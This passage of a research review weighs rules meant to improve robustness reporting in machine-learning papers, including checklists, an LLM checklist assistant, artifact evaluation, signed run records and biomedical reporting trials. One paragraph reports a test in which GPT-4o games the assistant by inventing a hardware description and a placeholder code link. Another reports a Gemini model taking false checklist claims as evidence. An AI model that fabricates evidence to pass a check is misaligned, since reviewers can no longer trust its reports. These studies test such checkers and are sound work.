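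The two findings are compatible. Fayolle and colleagues describe a trend in a small set of papers, and code sharing was also growing in fields without artifact evaluation. Artifact evaluation was usually optional too, so authors with messy or missing code could decline. Making it compulsory might do more, but no study covered here tested that.

### A language model as checker

Software could greatly reduce the work of checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which authors could upload a draft with its completed checklist before submitting it. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 received the authors' answer and justification, NeurIPS's guidelines and the text of the paper. It then provided suggested improvements and a verdict of "no concerns" or "needs improvement", both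 visible only to the authors.

Authors uploaded 184 different papers a total of 234 times. Of the 63 people who answered surveys before and after using the tool, about 70% found it useful and about 70% planned to change something. These people were volunteers, and they were significantly less enthusiastic after using the tool than before. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

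The tool was strict. It gave every checklist "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and it gave more than half of the checklists that verdict on 12 or more. Warnings this common do little to identify whose answers are false. Goldberg and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with expert judgements, so the trial doesn't show how often the tool was right.

Authors uploaded 40 papers a second time, which shows what they changed first.

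| Change between uploads | Papers, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least one answer | 22 |
| At least one justification | 39 |
| Error bars from "no" to "yes" | 3 |

When authors rewrote a justification, they at least doubled its length more than half the time. In the survey, 14 authors said they would improve their justifications, and 6 said they would add details about experiments, datasets or computing to the paper. At most two mentioned standard errors. The tool seems to have improved the forms more than the papers, and there is little sign that it led to new experiments. The three changes to "yes" on error bars could mean that authors had calculated error bars or had noticed ones already in the paper.

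Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, with three attempts and no changes to the paper. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware for one paper and a placeholder web address for missing code, and the assistant accepted both. The assistant read only text, so it couldn't follow links. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could help authors but might be "a poor substitute for human review".

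A newer model than GPT-4 had a similar weakness. In the bachelor's thesis *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) gave a small Gemini 3 model ten papers whose checklists falsely claimed a working link to code. In eight cases, the model took its evidence from the checklist. It did so despite a warning in capital letters not to trust the authors' answers, but deleting the checklist first prevented this. On 76 NeurIPS papers, the model was right 79% to 96% of the time about whether a paper documented its code, computing resources and settings. But it was right in only 14 of 40 cases when predicting whether independent researchers had managed to reproduce a paper. These samples are small, but the difference makes sense because reading a paper can't show whether its code runs.

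Agents can check authors' answers by running their code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which authors fill in one row for each figure or table of experimental results in the main text, so that the agent can find the computation behind it, and declare "yes", "partial" or "no" for each. The agent runs the code where feasible, compares the output with the published result and asks the authors to explain or fix any discrepancy. Authors would find it much harder to pass this check with an invented web address, but the venue has to pay for the computing and limit how much each paper gets.

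### Signed records of experiments

Artifact evaluation shows what the code does now, which may differ from what it did when the authors wrote the paper. Keita and Homan's proposal addresses that gap. They want conferences to require "nonrepudiable" results, meaning that authors could not later alter or deny the record of what their program produced. Their own software, K-Veritas, makes such a record in four steps:

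1. The authors put a short command in front of the one they normally use to start an experiment.
2. While the experiment runs, K-Veritas saves what the program prints, picks out the scores, and measures processor and memory use every second. It also computes a hash of each source file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.
3. At the end, it reduces the whole session to a single hash and sends only that to an independent server, so the data stay on the authors' machine.
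4. The server signs the hash with a secret key that the authors never hold. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.

If $R$ is the record, the signature is $\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}(\operatorname{Hash}(R))$. Keita and Homan require that, for a forged record $R^*$ with signature $\sigma^*$,

$$\Pr[\operatorname{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \text{ and } R^* \neq R] \leq \varepsilon_{\text{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}}.$$

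The terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so an author who changes a result from 60 to 94 after the run will fail the check.

This guarantee covers only what happens after K-Veritas has made the record. A one-line program that prints "accuracy: 94" would get a valid signature. Keita and Homan partly address this by letting reviewers look for hardware activity that fits the claimed experiment and by including a copy of the source code with the report, though authors may withhold some files. But hardware activity doesn't help reviewers check a quick evaluation. One genuine record in their public registry covers a run of 1.8 seconds with a measured processor time of 0.0 seconds, and the report states that this is too little to judge. Someone who controls the operating system could also feed K-Veritas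 false readings.

K-Veritas's most useful feature for robustness is its count of runs. It registers every run with the server, including failed ones, and its report gives the number that the authors kept. If A tested on shifted data under K-Veritas and dropped the result, a reviewer would see a discarded run and could ask about it. However, A could run that test without K-Veritas and record only the standard one. The count may also be hard to interpret in a large project, because researchers discard many runs for routine reasons such as bugs.

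Keita and Homan suggest that conferences make the records optional at first, then expected, and finally compulsory three to eight years after the first adoption. They accept that determined cheats will get around the system but argue that faking a result would at least take more than a text editor. Another objection is that whoever runs the server would have too much power over what counts as science. They reply that an independent non-profit should run the standard, that there should be several servers, and that a paper without a record could still be accepted. The last point is hard to reconcile with their final stage, in which a conference would reject such papers without review or flag them for extra scrutiny.

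By October 2026 the registry held 43 records, enough to show that the software works on varied experiments but not enough to show whether a requirement would reduce false results.

### A weak test, honestly reported

All these checks look for a mismatch between what authors say and what they did, so they don't catch an accurately reported test that is too narrow to support a claim of robustness. Suppose researchers test model A on images with a little random noise, accurately report a score of 91%, release their code and call A robust. They never test it on images with fog, where it would score 60%.

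| Method | Approximate cost | What it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers | Almost none | A truthful "yes" |
| Badge for verified code | Minutes per paper | Code that exists |
| Artifact evaluation | 13 hours per artifact at SC21 | 91% again |
| Checklist assistant | 15 model queries per paper | A test described in the text |
| Signed record | One extra command, plus the server | Proof that the program printed 91% |

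None of them would catch the problem. To see why, let $C$ be the conditions that A's authors claim it can handle, $T$ the ones they tested, and $s(c)$ its score under condition $c$. If every tested condition belongs to $C$, then

$$\min_{c \in T} s(c) \geq \min_{c \in C} s(c).$$

The worst score reported in the paper can't be lower than the true worst score, and may be much higher. Re-running the experiment checks the reported score. Judging whether the test was hard enough means estimating the gap between the two scores, which depends on conditions the authors never tried. Their code, data and logs don't contain that information, so someone has to know, for example, that cameras are used in fog, or that a defence against one kind of attack often fails against another. Keita and Homan acknowledge that verifying the numbers doesn't fix a poor experiment.

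The side-channel review shows how a paper can have one of the two kinds of quality without the other. Fayolle and colleagues first identified what each paper claimed, then marked a missing test as a flaw only if it weakened the evidence for that claim. For example, they did not fault a study of one Apple chip for testing only that chip. One of their criteria was whether an attack still works when other programs create noise on the same processor, which is a robustness test. Of the 81 papers where this criterion applied, 30 (37%) had no such evaluation and another 21 (26%) had an incomplete or unclear one. Of the 52 papers with relevant comparisons to earlier attacks, 35 (67%) made unfair ones, usually by copying numbers that other researchers had measured on different equipment.

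Although code became more available, the researchers saw no trend in the number of configurations that papers tested. Papers did cover slightly more hardware platforms, and those at security conferences seemed to have fewer flaws after 2020, when the USENIX Security Symposium introduced artifact evaluation. Stricter reviewing could also explain the apparent drop in flaws, and the set of papers is too small to tell. The papers aren't about machine learning, but they do provide the kind of count that machine learning lacks, of how many papers omit a robustness test that their own claims call for.

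Reviewers could also use this method. They would list the conditions that a paper's main claim covers and look for a test of each, which requires expertise more than computing. Four specialists annotated the 83 papers, with a second person checking every annotation, and they gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

Checks on execution can still help, because harder tests are quick to run once the code works. After an artifact reviewer has spent hours getting A to run, trying it on foggy images may take a few minutes. A venue could ask artifact reviewers to add one test of their own choice and let the authors reply to the result. Authors could not tune their method to a test they didn't know about, and the reviewer would have no reason to pick an easy one. However, most venues evaluate artifacts after acceptance, so the 60% result would usually come too late to affect the decision.

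## Evidence from impact statements, limitations sections and biomedical journals

Venues have also required authors to write about the social effects of their work, its limitations, and the design of animal experiments and clinical trials. Some of the evidence on these rules, including a randomised trial, is stronger than any available on machine-learning checklists. None of the rules concerns robustness, so this evidence is useful here only if authors would respond similarly to a robustness rule.

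### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that NeurIPS told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

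NeurIPS required an impact statement in the final version of every accepted paper, and about 91% of submissions included one. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers and judged 185 (10%) to be opt-outs, for example because the statement read only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

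The median impact statement was 138 words long. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on their statements, and respondents described the task as a burden.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that they varied widely in specificity. Some authors worked through a particular case, such as the effect of their method on parole decisions. Others named a broad field without explaining how their work would affect it, and some left out negative consequences. A few warned that their method could fail if its assumptions did not hold. These warnings are closely related to robustness evaluation, but they describe possible failures without measuring them.

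In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate impact statement with a question about negative impacts in its new checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. It still encouraged them to discuss negative impacts, but *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) found that only 768 of 2,334 papers (32.9%) discussed social impacts, compared with about 90% the year before.

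Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they may have missed some discussions. They read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussions. With so small a sample, the miss rate could be as high as 22%, which would raise the share of papers discussing impact to about 48%. Even then, a large share of authors stopped writing about impact once the one-year requirement ended.

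The 2021 guidelines also asked authors how they could reduce any harm. Liu and colleagues read 231 statements closely and found that 11% proposed a way to do so and 2.2% reported having done it.

ICML now requires an impact statement too, but it lets authors copy a stock sentence that mentions many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper on language models that build their own tools, still has the instructions from ICML's template where the statement should be, and a program that checked only for the heading would accept it.

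A robustness section would probably also appear in nearly every paper if it were compulsory, and disappear from most if it became optional. The impact statements are weak evidence of whether authors would run tests for such a section, because authors could write a statement in an evening from what they already knew.

### Limitations sections

Language-research conferences have kept their rule for longer. EMNLP made a limitations section compulsory in 2022, and ACL followed in 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,067 of these sections from papers published at the two conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the rule, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025.

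The limitations sections have a median length of about 140 words, similar to that of the impact statements. Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to sort the content into categories, and its labels agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers' labels agreed with each other. The average number of different limitations in a section rose from about 2.5 in 2022 to about 3 in 2025, so authors were writing less about each.

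By 2025, more than 65% of limitations sections mentioned limited scope, up from about 30% in 2020. The fastest-growing type of scope limitation was testing only models of a certain size. Such disclosures help readers judge robustness by identifying the conditions the authors did not test. The rule requiring these sections may not have caused the increase. Before 2022, only a few authors volunteered them, and large language models, which are expensive to test, spread at about the same time as the rule took effect.

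Authors much less often admitted that their method had performed badly, doing so in 7.5% of long ACL papers and 12.2% of short ones from 2021 to 2025. Nobody knows how many had a poor result to admit, but the rule lets authors choose which limitations to mention. In the running example, the paper on model A could truthfully say that only one size of model was tested and leave out the model's 60% score on shifted data.

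Some authors also softened the limitations they disclosed. When a different kind of statement followed a limitation, it was a plan for future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% if the order had been random. In 2025, 90 sections (1.4%) contained no explicit limitation. *LimGen* (2024), which includes a manual reading of 60 papers, also found many that presented future plans as limitations. But in more than half of the 60, readers could not easily have inferred the stated limitation from the rest of the paper, so the sections did add information.

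Whether reviewers penalise authors for admitting limitations is still unclear. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) states that authors fear rejection if they admit major weaknesses, but does not test whether the fear is justified. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), instructs reviewers to reward authors for openness about limitations and negative impacts, but reviewers may not comply.

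The closest experiment is *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which tested whether AI reviewers mark papers down when authors disclose that they used AI. It found no evidence of a penalty when AI had only assisted the authors. This is little evidence of how human reviewers react when they read that a method fails on shifted data. None of these studies measured $a_0 - a_w$, the quantity that matters for the earlier argument, which is how much an author's chance of acceptance falls when they admit a weakness in the paper. Researchers could estimate it by giving each volunteer reviewer the same paper either with or without the bad result.

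Experience with limitations sections applies fairly well to a rule that authors must state which conditions they did not test, but it gives little reason to expect that they would report a damaging result if they had one.

### A randomised trial at PLOS ONE

In the studies discussed so far, authors' habits could have changed for reasons unrelated to the rules. A trial at PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which authors had to complete a checklist.

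The checklist came from the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a report of an animal experiment should contain, including how researchers assigned animals to groups and housed them. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomised 1,689 manuscripts that PLOS ONE received between March and June 2015. For 845 of them, the journal told authors by email that they had to complete the checklist, with page numbers, before review could begin. The other 844 went through the normal process. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial.

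The journal enforced the checklist requirement weakly. If authors did not return the checklist, the journal asked once more and then sent the manuscript on anyway. Nobody compared completed checklists with the manuscripts.

PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the papers, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the control group. The researchers split the checklist's 20 main items into 38 narrower ones, and two trained assessors scored each paper on these items without knowing which group it belonged to. The main outcome was the share of papers that met every applicable item, which was zero in both groups. A low share was to be expected, because even if papers had a 95% chance of meeting each item independently, only $0.95^{38}$, or about 14%, would meet all 38.

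Reporting improved significantly on only one checklist item, which covers how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting. In the control group, 52.1% of papers described this, compared with 74.1% in the checklist group. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items without the checklist and 39.5% with it.

The checklist may have had a small effect on other items too. Reporting was higher in the checklist group for 29 of the 38 items, lower for six and the same for three. In an unplanned comparison, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group stated whether they had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is about 5 to 20 percentage points, but this was one of many comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. The figures for blinding, where the people measuring the results do not know which treatment each animal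 received, were almost identical, at 19.2% and 18.8%.

The checklist group's manuscripts spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the control group. The checklist therefore added a short delay at PLOS ONE and brought very little improvement. For robustness testing, the trial is good evidence against a long form that nobody checks, but it does not show what a short, enforced rule would do.

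### The Nature checklist

The Nature group's journals introduced a shorter checklist in May 2013. Authors in the life sciences completed it while revising their manuscripts, when they had the strongest reason to do what an editor asked. They had to state whether they had used each of four safeguards against bias and where the paper reported this.

*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared articles submitted to these journals before and after the change. To allow for general trends, the researchers matched each article with one from another publisher on a similar topic and from about the same date. They removed dates and journal names to make it harder for assessors to tell which group an article was in.

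Among articles on live animals, the share that addressed all four safeguards rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other publishers' journals it was one of 164 before and one of 189 after. The four safeguards improved by different amounts:

| Share of articles that addressed the safeguard | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 12% |
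| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| Calculating the number of animals needed | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| Excluding animals from the analysis | 14% | 31% | 12% |

The articles were not randomised, and the two sets differed in some ways, including country of origin: about 70% of the Nature articles came from the United States, compared with about 41% of the others. But reporting in the other journals barely changed, so a general trend cannot explain rises of more than 50 points in the Nature articles.

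The checklist did not improve everything. Before it was introduced, 54% of animal studies corrected for running multiple statistical tests, compared with 57% afterward. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, which compared *Nature* with the journal *Cell*, found no significant change in how often authors in either journal reported the animals' sex.

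An article could also address a safeguard by admitting that its authors had not used it. The experiments look worse when these articles are counted separately from those that reported using the safeguard.

| Articles in Nature journals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding: used | 4% | 23% |
| Blinding: not used, and the article says so | 2% | 40% |
| Calculation of animals needed: done | 2% | 15% |
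| Calculation of animals needed: not done, and the article says so | 2% | 49% |

Most of the gain came from authors admitting that they had not taken a precaution. These admissions are still valuable, because readers who know that an experiment was not blinded can treat its result with more caution. The rise in reported blinding, from 4% to 23%, might mean that more researchers blinded their experiments, or only that more of those who already did so reported it. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the rise, because most of the experiments were finished before authors completed the form.

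Under a robustness rule modelled on this one, editors would ask authors whether they had tested on shifted data and would accept "no" as an answer. The Nature results suggest that editors could get many more authors to answer in print, and that most of the new answers would be "no".

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a standard for reporting clinical trials, with a checklist and a diagram of what happened to the participants. More than 600 journals endorse it. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, endorsement typically means a statement in a journal's instructions to authors that supports, recommends or requires the standard.

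*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. The review expresses most effects as relative risks, meaning the share of trials reporting an item in endorsing journals divided by the share in other journals.

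| Item | Relative risk | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How the trial hid upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the number of patients | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

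If 30% of trials in other journals described how they hid the assignments, a relative risk of 1.81 would mean that about 54% did in endorsing journals. Reporting improved most for technical details that authors can easily leave out. It improved little or not at all for the background and the treatments, which most authors probably describe anyway. A question about robustness tests would be more like one about the technical details, since authors often omit these tests.

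None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised trial. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful researchers, and either could produce the same pattern. Turner and colleagues had too little information to tell whether editors enforced the standard. Their review is encouraging about reporting standards in general, but it cannot show how much a particular rule achieves.

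### Why the journals got different results

The PLOS ONE trial and the Nature study covered some of the same safeguards, but their results differed. At PLOS ONE, the share of papers reporting blinding was nearly the same in both groups. In the Nature journals, the share addressing it rose by 57 percentage points. The studies did not score blinding in exactly the same way, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

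Enforcement is the most obvious explanation. PLOS ONE allowed manuscripts to proceed without a checklist and never checked the answers, while Hair and colleagues describe substantial editorial involvement at the Nature journals. They also cite an earlier randomised trial in which checking manuscripts against reporting guidelines during peer review significantly improved them. That trial is more direct evidence for enforcement than a comparison between two publishers.

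Claims of compliance can be unreliable when no one checks them. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018, of which 18 claimed to follow the ARRIVE guidelines. None of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist, but some of the answers did not match the papers.

Encouraging rigour without requiring it also seems to have little effect. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used software to score how well papers reported such safeguards. *Nature*'s average score rose by nearly two points within a few years of its campaign, while the average at *PNAS*, which had published several reports calling for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

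The Nature journals also differed from PLOS ONE in ways that could matter as much as enforcement. Their checklist had 10 main items, compared with 20 in ARRIVE, and authors received it when they were already close to publication in a very prestigious journal, so they had a strong reason to do whatever the editor asked. No study here varied enforcement while keeping the form's length, the timing and the journal the same, so how much each contributed is unknown.

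Machine-learning conferences have mostly used the weaker approach and rarely compare checklist answers with the text. This might help explain why the study of five conferences found no general acceleration in reporting. NeurIPS (2021) described even its ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Artifact evaluation involves closer checking but is usually optional.

The biomedical results suggest that conferences should ask a few precise questions rather than use a long form, and make someone responsible for comparing each answer with the paper. If authors had to give a page number, a reviewer could check the answer to "Did you test on data from another source, and what was the score?" in a minute. Checking it for every paper submitted to the NeurIPS main track in 2025 would take about 360 hours.

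### Describing work and doing more of it

Authors could comply with nearly all these rules by describing work they had already done. A required robustness test is a new experiment, which takes more work and may produce a result the authors would prefer not to publish.

Let $d$ be the share of authors who run a test on shifted data, and $r$ the share of those who report it. Readers then see the result in a share $dr$ of papers. If 30% of authors run the test and half of them report it, readers see the result in 15% of papers. A perfectly enforced disclosure rule could raise $r$ to 1 and double that share to 30%, but the other 70% of papers would contain only an admission that nobody ran the test. Raising the share further requires raising $d$, and these studies provide much less evidence about that.

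The best evidence comes from a minor item on the Nature checklist. Authors who worked with cell cultures had to report whether they had recently tested them for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant. The share reporting a test rose from 1 of 97 articles to 33 of 127 (26%), while in the other journals it stayed at about 1%. Unlike a blinded experiment, this test can be done while an article is under revision, so some authors may have run it because of the rule. Others had probably always tested their cells but not reported it. The share reporting another check, which confirms that cells are of the type the authors believed, rose only from 1% to 7%, which was not a significant change.

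Even if all those mycoplasma tests were new, about three quarters of the articles did not report one. The test also has a standard procedure and usually does not affect the main finding, and a test on shifted data might lack both advantages.

Robustness tests, however, can be run on a finished model at any time, provided that the researchers still have it, whereas blinding and sample-size calculations have to be planned before an experiment begins. A conference could therefore accept a paper on condition that the final version reports a specified test, and an editor could check that the result is included. Authors would have the most reason to comply at that point, as they did with the Nature checklist, but a bad result would usually come too late to affect the acceptance decision, as with artifact evaluation.

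A conference could also repeat the PLOS ONE design. It could randomly choose which authors must report a robustness test, tell them when they register their abstracts, and later count how many papers in each group contain one. It would need about 300 papers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Authors would soon hear about the experiment from each other, and some in the control group might run the test anyway, which would make the rule look less effective than it was.
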